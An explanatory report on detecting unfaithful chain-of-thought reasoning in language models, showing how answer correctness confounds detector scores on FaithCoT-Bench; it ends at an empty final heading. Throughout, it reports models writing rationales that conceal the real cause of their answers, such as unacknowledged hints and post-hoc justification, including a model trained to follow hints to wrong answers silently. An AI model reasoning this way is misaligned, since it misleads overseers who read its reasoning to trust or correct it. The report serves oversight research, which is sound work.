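# Answer correctness as a confounder in the evaluation of detectors of unfaithful reasoning

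## What is unfaithful reasoning, and how does it differ from a wrong answer?

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm will typically square the legs, add the squares, take the root to get a hypotenuse of 13 cm, and add the three sides to get 30 cm. Models often do better on mathematics and logic when they write out the steps, which is the main reason for having them do it. The steps also look like an account of how the model reached its answer, and many people now read them that way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique and estimated that a central claim in 217 of them depends on that reading.

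A model's account of how it reached its answer can be false. In a hypothetical example from Barez and colleagues, the prompt for the triangle problem also contains the incorrect line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy this line into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning where the figure came from. Its written reasoning still looks like a calculation, but the answer came from the line in the prompt.

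Reasoning is faithful if it actually produced the model's answer and unfaithful if it did not. This is distinct from whether the answer is correct. A detector is any method that scores how likely a piece of reasoning is to be unfaithful. Researchers test detectors on labeled examples, in which unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers tend to occur together. A detector can therefore look good when it is only detecting wrong answers.

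### Why anyone needs a verdict on a single case

In practice, unfaithful reasoning matters for oversight, where a person or automated system reads a model's reasoning to decide whether to trust its answer, usually without an answer key. If the reasoning is unfaithful, the reader is checking something other than how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the model writes in its reasoning that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe this reasoning will look for a fault that doesn't exist.

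*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models acknowledge using hints about the answer that were inserted into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. These averages are a reason to be wary of both models, but an overseer cannot tell from them whether the reasoning behind a particular answer is unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the task as a yes-or-no decision about one question and one chain of thought.

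### What faithfulness does and does not require

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definition, taken from earlier work, that faithful reasoning "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) defines faithfulness causally, requiring that the stated reasoning produce the answer. The answer's correctness is not part of either definition.

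Some definitions of faithfulness include correctness. In an earlier version of their paper, Barez and colleagues called an explanation faithful only if it was procedurally correct as well as accurate about the model's decision process. Under that definition, any logical error makes the reasoning unfaithful, so some of the association between errors and unfaithfulness follows from the definition itself. The 2026 version lists four conditions: each step should matter to the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, the steps should disclose every important cause, and they should be sound. It calls the four jointly necessary but also says that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason incorrectly, and these two claims are hard to reconcile. Shen and colleagues were clearer, telling their annotators to count reasoning as faithful even where some steps contain factual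 or logical errors.

The most familiar kind of unfaithful reasoning is post-hoc reasoning, in which the steps justify an answer the model had already settled on, even though they are written before it. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short and made the model answer anyway. They found that the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of grade-school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. They also warn that post-hoc reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful. A model might reach an answer and then accurately write down the process it had used, which would satisfy the "accurately represents" wording. It would still fail the causal wording, because the steps were written too late to produce the answer. Shen and colleagues treat post-hoc reasoning as grounds for labeling a chain unfaithful, and do the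 same for chains that read coherently but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer.

An error in a model's written reasoning does not by itself show whether that reasoning is faithful. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, marked the first false step in 237 model-written solutions to hard physics questions, and found 24 that reached the correct answer despite a genuine error. Such a solution may be faithful, if the model did use the faulty step and its effect happened to cancel out. It may also be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a model that works out a hypotenuse as 16, then continues with the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change. The text leaves out whatever produced the 13.

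*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes faithfulness as a relation between the written trace and the model's computation, so the trace alone cannot establish whether the reasoning is faithful. Angdembay and colleagues show a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, answering E to an algebra problem and then, after a hint, writing a derivation of B that never mentions the hint. A reader who saw only the second response would have no reason to suspect it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) argues more generally that no gold standard exists, and that human judgements of faithfulness may be methodologically unsound while so little of a model's internal process is visible. Human labels are still the best evidence available for many purposes, but they are informed guesses from surface signs.

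### The four combinations

Since an answer can be correct or wrong and the reasoning behind it faithful or unfaithful, there are four cases.

*Correct and faithful.* Lanham and colleagues asked a model what percentage of an imaginary population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly answered 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it computed 6% and picked a different option. The answer changed with the steps, as expected if the steps produced it, but a single altered run doesn't prove that they did.

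A correct answer can come with reasoning that is labelled unfaithful. In FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of model reasoning that experts labelled by hand, a model was asked what the word "coma" originally stood for. It traced the word to the Greek for deep sleep and concluded that it did not stand for anything, which is the correct option. The annotators labelled the reasoning unfaithful because, in their view, it overturned its earlier steps without explanation. One could dispute this label, since a word borrowed from Greek is not an acronym and the steps are fairly consistent. Labels in this field are judgements about a text, and another careful reader might not share them.

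Reasoning can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a shop has 17 boxes of six eggs and gives away 20 eggs, and a model has to work out how many remain. It writes that 17 times 6 is 112, subtracts 20, and answers 92. The product is really 102, so the correct answer is 82. If the model did use its figure of 112, and would have answered 82 had it multiplied correctly, then the text accurately records how it reached the wrong answer, and a reader can find the mistake in a few seconds.

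A response can be both wrong and unfaithful. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet in settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. In one example, the question is which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases cancer risk, and the hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and does not mention the hint. Searching this argument for a faulty step is wasted effort, because no step in it is the reason for the answer.

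The last two cases can look much alike to an overseer with no answer key, and so can the first two. The detector is meant to tell them apart.

### Four families of detector

In a perturbation test, the experimenter deletes a step of the model's reasoning, cuts the reasoning short or inserts a mistake, and then has the model answer again. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the altered step, and the experimenter takes that as a sign of unfaithfulness.

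Other methods track the probability that the model assigns to its answer as the steps accumulate, which should generally rise if the reasoning is faithful. Some methods combine the two ideas. For example, the step-removal score averages how much the answer's probability changes when single steps are deleted.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to rate the faithfulness of another model's reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score each chain of thought from 0 to 100. They withheld the answer key and stated in the prompt that the score should not measure correctness.

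A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, rather than on the text. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) gives an example in which a model switches its answer from A to B after a hint. A judge reading the chain of thought missed the hint's influence, but a probe flagged it.

### Scoring a detector: AUROC

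Most of the results that matter for comparing detectors come as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is less helpful than the meaning. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. To compute it, pair every unfaithful example with every faithful one, count a win whenever the unfaithful example scores higher, count a tie as half a win, and divide by the number of pairs:

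AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ (unfaithful examples × faithful examples)

Five invented examples are enough to see it work.

| Example | Label | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | unfaithful | 80 |
| B | unfaithful | 30 |
| C | faithful | 70 |
| D | faithful | 20 |
| E | faithful | 10 |

Two unfaithful and three faithful examples make six pairs. A scores higher than C, D and E, which gives three wins. B scores lower than C but higher than D and E, which gives two more. The AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If D had scored 30 instead of 20, it would have tied with B, the total would have dropped to 4.5, and the AUROC would have been 0.75. Ties are common in practice. For example, nearly all the scores that Angdembay and colleagues got from their judge fell on seven values.

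A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank the two classes in the wrong order. Reversing the order of the five scores above would give an AUROC of 1/6, or about 0.17, which is as informative as 0.83 to anyone who knows to reverse the ranking.

This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so nobody has to choose a cut-off above which reasoning counts as "unfaithful". Shen and colleagues mainly report F1, which does need a cut-off. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful examples that the detector flags. It also changes with how common unfaithful examples are in the test set.

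An AUROC does not show why the unfaithful examples scored higher. In the table, A may have scored higher than D because of something in A's reasoning, or because of some other difference between the two that affects the detector's score.

### Confounders

A confounder is a third factor related to both of the things being compared, which makes them correlate even when neither has much to do with the other. In a primary school, for example, children with bigger feet tend to read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more years of lessons. Using shoe size to detect good readers would give a respectable AUROC across the whole school, but one close to 0.5 among children of exactly the same age.

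Answer correctness can be a confounder in tests of detectors. It is correlated with the label if wrong answers more often come with unfaithful reasoning, and with the detector's score if something about wrong answers raises that score. When both are true, the detector separates faithful from unfaithful reasoning across the whole test set, but may do so poorly among answers that are all correct or all wrong.

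Li and colleagues encountered a similar problem. On a small balanced set of cases, their monitor correctly distinguished answers that a hint had changed from those it had not. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so they concluded that the test had not shown that the reasoning improved detection.

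## How often do wrong answers and unfaithful reasoning occur together, and why?

Correctness can confound a test of detectors only if wrong answers and unfaithful labels tend to occur together. The main evidence that they do comes from FaithCoT-Bench, which Angdembay and colleagues believe is the only benchmark with expert faithfulness labels for individual chains of thought. The association there is moderate, its size depends on the version of the labels, and nobody has established its cause.

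### The benchmark and its labels

Shen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) built their benchmark from 100 logic questions from China's civil service examination (LogiQA), 100 factual questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and 100 algebra word problems (AQuA). They added 78 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult specialist questions. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered the questions.

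Two experts in language-model reasoning then labelled the chains of thought in three rounds. They first worked separately, recording whether each chain was faithful, how confident they were and, if it was unfaithful, why and at which steps. Next they discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, trying to persuade each other. Finally, they checked each other's labels and discarded any case they still disagreed on. Their final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the four subjects. These values are high, but the experts had already discussed their disagreements, and two people working independently from the same instructions would probably agree less.

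The annotators attributed about 42% of the unfaithful cases to post-hoc reasoning and 58% to steps that look coherent but are causally disconnected, which the paper calls spurious reasoning chains. During the discussions, they divided these two causes into eight signs.

| Cause | Sign | Share of that cause |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | Argues at length for the chosen option and neglects the others | 42.0% |
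| Post-hoc | Gives little or no analysis of the rejected options | 25.5% |
| Post-hoc | Revises earlier conclusions to fit the final answer | 14.4% |
| Post-hoc | Expresses confidence without real support | 18.1% |
| Spurious | Skips essential steps | 47.7% |
| Spurious | Reverses a conclusion without explanation | 13.6% |
| Spurious | Offers weak or irrelevant justification | 26.1% |
| Spurious | Consists mostly of incoherent or irrelevant steps | 12.5% |

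The figures for unexplained reversals and incoherent chains are uncertain, because the paper's statistics use different names for those two signs from its definitions.

### Two sets of counts

The counts in the benchmark paper differ from those in the data released in May 2026. The first five rows below come from Shen and colleagues and from Angdembay and colleagues' audit of the release. The percentages are calculated from those rows.

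| | Paper | May 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, faithful | 605 | 682 |
| Correct, unfaithful | 185 | 107 |
| Wrong, faithful | 189 | 281 |
| Wrong, unfaithful | 204 | 233 |
| Total | 1,183 | 1,303 |
| Unfaithful, among correct answers | 23% | 14% |
| Unfaithful, among wrong answers | 52% | 45% |
| Wrong, among unfaithful cases | 52% | 69% |
| Wrong, among faithful cases | 24% | 29% |

Unfaithful reasoning is a little over twice as common behind wrong answers as behind correct ones in the paper's version, and more than three times as common in the release. But many wrong answers have faithful reasoning, including most of those in the release (281 of 514).

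Shen and colleagues summarise the association with the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. For the paper's counts it is

φ = (605 × 204 − 185 × 189) ÷ √(790 × 393 × 794 × 389) = 0.286

where the four numbers under the root are the totals of correct, wrong, faithful and unfaithful cases. The same formula gives 0.354 for the release. They also report a mutual information of 0.057, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning whether the answer is correct. The counts reproduce this figure if the unit is bits. Since the uncertainty in the label is about 0.91 bits to begin with, correctness removes only 6% of it.

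They conclude that wrong answers and unfaithful reasoning are only weakly associated. That is a fair conclusion if the question is whether an answer's correctness shows if the reasoning in an individual case is faithful. But even a weak association could matter in a test of detectors, because many detectors do only modestly better than chance and the association could account for some of that advantage.

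The share of unfaithful chains with wrong answers rose from 52% in the paper to 69% in the release. This is mainly because the release has 78 fewer unfaithful chains with correct answers, despite having 120 more labelled chains overall. At least 78 chains in that group must therefore have been relabelled or removed. Angdembay and colleagues could not trace the changes because the older labels are no longer public. They call the 69% figure sensitive to the release and advise against relying heavily on it.

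### The swapped codes

Each labelled chain in the release has a yes-or-no unfaithfulness label and a code from 1 to 4 that combines faithfulness with correctness. In the data, code 1 means faithful reasoning with a wrong answer, 2 means unfaithful reasoning with a wrong answer, 3 means faithful reasoning with a correct answer, and 4 means unfaithful reasoning with a correct answer. The data's README had "correct" and "wrong" swapped.

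An analyst who trusted the README would have found unfaithful reasoning behind 45% of correct answers and 14% of wrong ones, and so would have reported the association with its sign reversed.

Angdembay and colleagues checked the codes in three ways. First, they compared them with the answers and answer keys in the same release. Of the 682 chains with code 3, 679 had the correct answer, while only one of the 281 with code 1 did. Second, they recomputed the models' accuracies, which matched the benchmark paper only if codes 3 and 4 meant "correct". Third, they found that the release's step-removal scores were consistent with that reading. The discrepancy was reported on the repository's public issue tracker on 9 July 2026, and the README has been correct since 27 July. The labels themselves had not been swapped, so the error does not undermine the totals in the benchmark paper.

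Some smaller uncertainties remain. The four-way code and the yes-or-no label disagree about faithfulness for 56 of the 1,303 chains. With the yes-or-no label instead, 261 of 382 unfaithful cases (68%) have wrong answers, so the choice of label hardly matters. Another 105 chains coded as wrong, 80 of them with code 1, have no readable answer in the stored data, so their codes could not be confirmed against the answer key.

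### Hard questions

Hard questions may lead to both wrong answers and unfaithful reasoning, because a model that can't solve a question picks an option anyway and invents a plausible justification. Shen and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning in 18% of chains for easy LogiQA questions and 38% for hard ones. For the biomedical questions, the rate was 20% on those they classed as in-distribution (broadly, similar to the models' training data) and 74% on the rest.

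Models also make more errors on hard questions, so difficulty probably accounts for some of the association. The figures do not show how much, because each rate combines correct and wrong answers. Finding out would require comparing correct and wrong answers to equally hard questions. The paper also reports that unfaithfulness rises on very easy questions, where a model may settle on the answer at once and justify it afterwards. Such cases would weaken the association, because models seldom get very easy questions wrong.

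Whether a model answers a question correctly also depends partly on chance. Angdembay and colleagues collected 185 mathematics problems that Llama first got wrong and then answered correctly after a hint. When they asked again without the hint, Llama solved 59% of them. A wrong answer may therefore come from a bad attempt at a question the model can solve, and grouping questions by difficulty will not fully account for this variation.

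The benchmark's comparison of two models on AQuA is weak evidence against this explanation. Qwen answered 88.6% of the questions correctly and Llama 75.3%, yet 26.0% of Qwen's chains were unfaithful, compared with 22.0% of Llama's. If trouble with the questions were the main cause of unfaithfulness, Llama should have had the higher rate. But with at most 100 chains per model, the four-point difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also between whole models, so Qwen could be more prone to unfaithful reasoning in general and still be unfaithful most often on the questions it gets wrong.

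An earlier study of whole models fits the AQuA result. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), as described by Angdembay and colleagues, found that a model's unfaithfulness score, which is based on how often its answers flip, largely tracks its accuracy. More accurate models therefore tend to score as more unfaithful.

### What the annotators knew

If the annotators knew which answers were wrong, they may have read the reasoning for those answers with more suspicion. Shen and colleagues instructed them to read the question, the chain of thought and the final answer, and told them that their task was "not about whether the final answer is correct". The instruction sheet does not mention an answer key, but an expert can often solve an algebra problem without one, so the annotators could still have recognized some wrong answers.

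Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the annotators could see whether the answers were correct, and they accept that unfaithful labels may be concentrated on wrong answers partly because of how the annotators worked. They argue that their wider findings should not be dismissed, because the difference between detection on correct and on wrong answers persists when they use the yes-or-no label, and some of their other results persist on examples that they labelled by giving the model a hint, with no annotator involved.

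Neither reply is much evidence about these frequencies. The same two annotators assigned the yes-or-no label, and they had the same information for every label. The hint-based examples all end in correct answers, so they cannot be used to measure how often wrong answers have unfaithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues seem to agree, since they limit their claim about where unfaithfulness is concentrated to this benchmark's annotations.

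### Signs that resemble errors

Annotators might have produced some of the association even without knowing which answers were correct, because several of the eight signs resemble ordinary mistakes. The definition of an invalid reasoning chain includes "nonsensical algebra" as an example, and such algebra will usually lead to a wrong answer whether or not the model relied on it. The post-hoc signs have a milder version of this problem, because a chain that argues for a wrong option has to neglect the right one somewhere, and neglecting other options is a sign of unfaithfulness.

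In one published example, the question asks for the main meaning of a passage about public ceremonies for ancestors. The model's reasoning first states that the passage calls for better regulation of the ceremonies, which is the correct option, but then concludes that the passage is about promoting traditional culture. This unexplained leap made the answer wrong, and it is also why the annotators labelled the reasoning unfaithful. However, a model that misread the passage and accurately reported its misreading could have produced the same text.

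In another example, the correct answer comes with false reasoning. Asked for the surname of a man who became notorious in New York in the 1980s, the model answers "Goetz" after describing a subway incident that never happened. The annotators labelled this chain unfaithful, but their stated reason was that the model had considered several candidates without explaining its final choice. They seem to have followed the instruction not to penalise factual errors as such.

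The annotators also do not seem to have simply treated errors as unfaithfulness, since they labelled wrong answers faithful 189 times in the paper's version and 281 times in the release. So the overlap between signs and errors cannot explain everything, though it could still explain a good part of a moderate association. A table showing how often each sign occurs with correct and with wrong answers would help, but the paper gives only the overall frequencies.

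### An uneven mix of models and subjects

An association can also appear in pooled data without existing in any of the separate groups. Suppose a benchmark has 100 answers in an easy subject and 100 in a hard one. Whether or not the answer is correct, 10% of chains are unfaithful in the easy subject and 50% are in the hard one.

| | Correct answers | of which unfaithful | Wrong answers | of which unfaithful |
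|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy subject | 90 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Hard subject | 10 | 5 | 90 | 45 |
| Both | 100 | 14 | 100 | 46 |

Within each subject, unfaithful reasoning is equally common among correct and wrong answers. In the combined data, 14% of correct answers and 46% of wrong ones have unfaithful reasoning, almost exactly as in the real release. The totals alone therefore can't rule out that the real figures arose in the same way.

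The answers in FaithCoT-Bench are unevenly distributed across subjects and models. Angdembay and colleagues report that biomedical questions account for 29% of the wrong answers in the release but only 1.5% of the correct ones. In Shen and colleagues' counts, the two small open models produced 141 of the 204 wrong answers with unfaithful reasoning, but only 217 of the 605 correct answers with faithful reasoning.

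The mix of subjects can produce the association, though, only if the rate of unfaithful reasoning among wrong answers differs between subjects. Shen and colleagues describe task type as a strong influence, with models inventing explanations when they lack the relevant knowledge, but the effect appears much weaker in their counts. Subtracting the subject figures they quote from the totals gives 165 wrong answers in logic and algebra, 81 with unfaithful reasoning (49%), and 228 in TruthfulQA and biology, 123 with unfaithful reasoning (54%). This five-point difference is far smaller than the forty points in the invented example. Biology alone may differ more from the other subjects, and the same calculation is not possible for the models, so this is evidence against only one version of the explanation.

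Angdembay and colleagues tested how much the association depends on particular groups by repeatedly resampling the eight combinations of model and subject for the two open models. They calculated the AUROC of incorrectness as a predictor of the unfaithful label. Its 95% interval ran from 0.62 to 0.75, above the 0.5 that would mean no association, so the result evidently does not depend on one unusual group. This does not show that the association holds within every group, and in biology they found it close to chance. That exception is hard to interpret because the whole release has only about a dozen correct biomedical answers.

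### Studies that find a weak link or none

Other ways of measuring unfaithfulness give a less consistent picture. In an early study, *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) examined how models recover from errors. They took valid solutions to mathematics word problems, changed a number that the answer depended on, and had the model continue. If the final answer was still correct, the model had recovered. Annotators counted the recovery as faithful if the text acknowledged the error, redid the calculation or stated the right value directly afterwards, and as unfaithful if the right value reappeared with no visible source.

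On MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the researchers raised one number by 1. GPT-4 still reached the correct answer in 77% of cases, and nearly all of these recoveries were faithful. Claude 3 Opus recovered in 67% of cases, but only 5% of all its responses were faithful recoveries. Both models recovered more often when the researchers raised the number by 101 instead, which is easier to notice. GPT-4's rate of faithful recovery rose from 72% to 96%, while Claude's rate of unfaithful recovery rose from 63% to 93%.

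The same change thus made correct answers more common in both models and unfaithful reasoning more common in one of them. In Claude's responses, a wrong final answer was probably a better sign than a correct one that the model had relied on the altered steps. However, the study used old models and artificial errors, and its design almost guarantees that some correct answers will come with faulty text. When Yee and colleagues examined 74 solutions that GPT-4 had got wrong without any interference, only seven contained the kind of carried-through calculation error they had been simulating.

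Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, used a measure that needs no human labels of faithfulness. A language model first maps out which earlier steps each step logically requires. The researchers then calculate how much the tested model's predictions depend on those supporting steps and how much they depend on other earlier steps:

unfaithfulness = dependence on other steps ÷ total dependence on earlier steps

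They calculate this for the final answer alone and for the whole chain. As a check, they privately gave the model Qwen3-30B an answer and told it not to acknowledge having received it. The unfaithfulness of the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, so the measure responds modestly to hidden influence.

To compare wrong and correct answers they used Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random correct one, minus the probability that it scores lower. It equals twice the AUROC minus one, so 0 means no association. These are the values for Qwen3-30B:

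| Question set | Unfaithfulness of the answer | Unfaithfulness of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| Omni-MATH-2 (harder mathematics) | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.25 | −0.18 |

The sign changes between the two kinds of question, in opposite directions for the two scores. For a yes-or-no label, Cliff's delta is the difference between the two rates of unfaithfulness, so its value for FaithCoT-Bench is 0.28 in the paper and 0.32 in the release. Liu and colleagues' values are all smaller, and half are negative.

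They found that, across their models and question sets, the unfaithfulness of the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty about it, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. This fits the idea that models depart from their stated reasoning when they are struggling, but a struggling model can still be right. Qwen3-30B's wrong answers also depended more on the logically supporting steps than its correct answers did, with deltas of 0.25 to 0.53, although the effect was weaker in the other models.

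Liu and colleagues calculated each figure for one model on one question set, so an uneven mix of models or subjects could not have created an association. Nor could an annotator's opinion of the answer have influenced the score. They found no consistent link between wrong answers and unfaithfulness, which we would expect if uneven mixes and annotators' opinions produced much of the association in FaithCoT-Bench. But the two studies also measure different properties. A model that guesses and then writes a tidy justification may, once the text exists, depend on exactly the steps that logic requires. Liu and colleagues would give that chain a low unfaithfulness score, while an annotator who noticed the neglected options might well label it unfaithful.

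## How can a detector score well by tracking correctness alone?

Wrong answers and unfaithful labels are only moderately associated in FaithCoT-Bench, but the association is strong enough for a rule to score respectably without using the reasoning. This rule, the correctness baseline, labels a chain of thought unfaithful if its answer is wrong and faithful if its answer is correct. It needs the answer key, so an overseer could not use it in practice. Angdembay and colleagues compare it with detectors that are meant to do more than find wrong answers.

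### The baseline's AUROC

In the May 2026 release, 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains have wrong answers, and so do 281 of the 963 faithful ones. The baseline therefore flags 68.5% of the unfaithful chains and 29.2% of the faithful ones. Call these shares t and f. In a random pair of one unfaithful and one faithful chain, the baseline ranks the unfaithful one higher if it flags only that one, which has probability t(1 − f). It ties if it flags both or neither, which has probability tf + (1 − t)(1 − f). Adding the wins to half the ties gives

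AUROC = (1 + t − f) ÷ 2 = (1 + 0.685 − 0.292) ÷ 2 = 0.697

This figure is calculated from the counts. Angdembay and colleagues report 0.703 for the full labelled set and 0.696 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.73) for a subset of 633 chains from the two open models. The formula gives 0.704 with the yes-or-no label, so the small difference on the full set probably comes from the choice of label.

The benchmark paper's earlier counts give the baseline a lower AUROC. In those counts, it flags 204 of 389 unfaithful chains and 189 of 794 faithful ones, for an AUROC of (1 + 0.524 − 0.238) ÷ 2 = 0.643. A detector that scored 0.67 on both versions would score above the baseline on one and below it on the other. Anyone comparing a detector with this baseline has to recalculate the baseline's AUROC on the exact set of labels used to test the detector.

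### Splitting the score into pairs

The release contains 340 × 963 = 327,420 pairs of one unfaithful and one faithful chain, which fall into four groups according to whether each chain's answer is correct. The figures in this table are calculated from the counts.

| Unfaithful chain's answer | Faithful chain's answer | Pairs | Share | Baseline's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 65,473 | 20.0% | Tie |
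| Correct | Correct | 72,974 | 22.3% | Tie |
| Wrong | Correct | 158,906 | 48.5% | Win |
| Correct | Wrong | 30,067 | 9.2% | Loss |

Only 42% of the pairs compare two chains whose answers are both correct or both wrong. The baseline ties on these pairs and gets half credit, which adds 21.1 percentage points to its score. In the rest, one answer is correct and the other is wrong, and the unfaithful chain has the wrong answer about five times out of six. The baseline wins those pairs, which are 48.5% of the total. The wins and the half credit add up to the same 0.697.

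A detector can get this result without producing ties. Suppose it gives every wrong answer a random score between 60 and 100 and every correct answer a random score between 0 and 40. Its AUROC is about 0.5 among wrong answers and among correct ones, so it can't distinguish faithful from unfaithful reasoning in either group. Its pooled AUROC is still about 0.70.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proved that an overall AUROC can be split into a weighted average of comparisons within and between groups. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) gives the same split with the numbers of pairs as weights, as in the table above.

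Kallus and Zhou studied scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. One model's AUROC was similar within each group, at 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white defendants, but these results hid a difference between the groups. The model rated white people who did not reoffend as lower risk than Black people who did with probability 0.81, but it rated Black people who did not reoffend as lower risk than white people who did with probability only 0.60. Evaluations of faithfulness detectors risk the opposite problem, in which comparisons between groups hide a detector's lack of skill within them.

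### How much tracking it takes

A real detector has no answer key, so it can track correctness only imperfectly. Let c be the probability that it scores a random wrong answer higher than a random correct one, counting ties as half. If its score carries no other information about faithfulness, then

pooled AUROC = 0.5 + (c − 0.5) × (t − f)

In the release, t − f is 0.393, so a detector with c = 0.8 would have a pooled AUROC of 0.62 even with no skill within either group. Angdembay and colleagues found that their LLM judge's scores predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684. Tracking correctness that strongly would by itself yield a pooled AUROC of only 0.57, so it cannot account for most of the judge's advantage over chance.

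The formula also shows that a detector that fails to beat the baseline may still be doing more than tracking correctness. To score 0.65 by tracking correctness alone, a detector would need c = 0.88, which means it would have to be very good at spotting wrong answers. A detector that is poor at this and still scores 0.65 must be picking up something else. Angdembay and colleagues infer from the baseline's high score that metric-based detection "largely reduces to accuracy prediction". The pooled scores do not establish this, because two detectors can reach the same AUROC by ranking different pairs correctly. The pooled scores do show that a score below about 0.70 on this release is not by itself evidence of any skill at telling faithful from unfaithful reasoning.

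### Detectors that score lower on wrong answers

Correctness can also make a good detector look bad. If something about wrong answers lowers the unfaithfulness scores it assigns, it will misrank many of the pairs that contain a wrong, unfaithful chain and a correct, faithful one. These make up almost half of all pairs.

The table below shows the correctness baseline and five hypothetical detectors. Each column gives the probability that the detector ranks the unfaithful chain higher in one kind of pair, and the pooled AUROC is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind in the release. For the third and fourth rows, the calculation assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width and that a wrong answer moves the score by as much as unfaithfulness does.

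| Detector | Both wrong | Both correct | Unfaithful wrong, faithful correct | Unfaithful correct, faithful wrong | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Moderate skill, ignores correctness | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Same skill, wrong answers score higher | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Same skill, wrong answers score lower | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
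| Same skill, all wrong answers score below all correct ones | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Perfect skill in each group, all wrong answers score below all correct ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The baseline and the moderately skilled detector have the same pooled score, but only the detector can tell faithful from unfaithful reasoning when both answers are correct or both are wrong. The detectors in the middle four rows are equally skilled within each group, but their pooled scores range from 0.39 to 0.76. Another detector makes no mistakes within either group, yet its pooled score is barely above chance.

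### Accuracy, F1 and Cohen's kappa

Shen and colleagues scored detectors by accuracy, F1 and Cohen's kappa rather than by AUROC. All three compare a detector's verdicts with the human labels, and none adjusts for whether the answer was correct. The correctness baseline therefore also scores well on some of them, as calculated from the two sets of counts.

| | Paper | May 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
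| Baseline's accuracy | 68% | 70% |
| Accuracy of calling every chain faithful | 67% | 74% |
| Baseline's F1 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| F1 of calling every chain unfaithful | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Baseline's kappa | 0.29 | 0.34 |

On the release, the baseline is less accurate than calling every chain faithful, because most chains are faithful and the baseline wrongly flags 281 of them. Someone who looked only at accuracy might mistakenly conclude that correctness doesn't help predict faithfulness.

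F1 ignores the chains that a detector correctly leaves unflagged, so the large faithful majority does not dominate it. For the release, the baseline's F1 is

2 × 233 ÷ (2 × 233 + 281 + 107) = 0.55

where 281 is the number of false alarms and 107 the number of unfaithful chains it misses. The formula gives the same credit for a correct flag whether the detector found a fault in the reasoning or only noticed a wrong answer.

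Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for agreement that comes from a confounder. It subtracts the agreement expected if the detector's flags and the labels were unrelated, then divides by the most that could remain. On the release, the baseline agrees with 70.2% of the labels, and 55.0% would be expected by chance, so its kappa is (0.702 − 0.550) ÷ (1 − 0.550) = 0.34. Its kappa is above zero because its flags are related to the labels through correctness.

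### Why a low phi still matters

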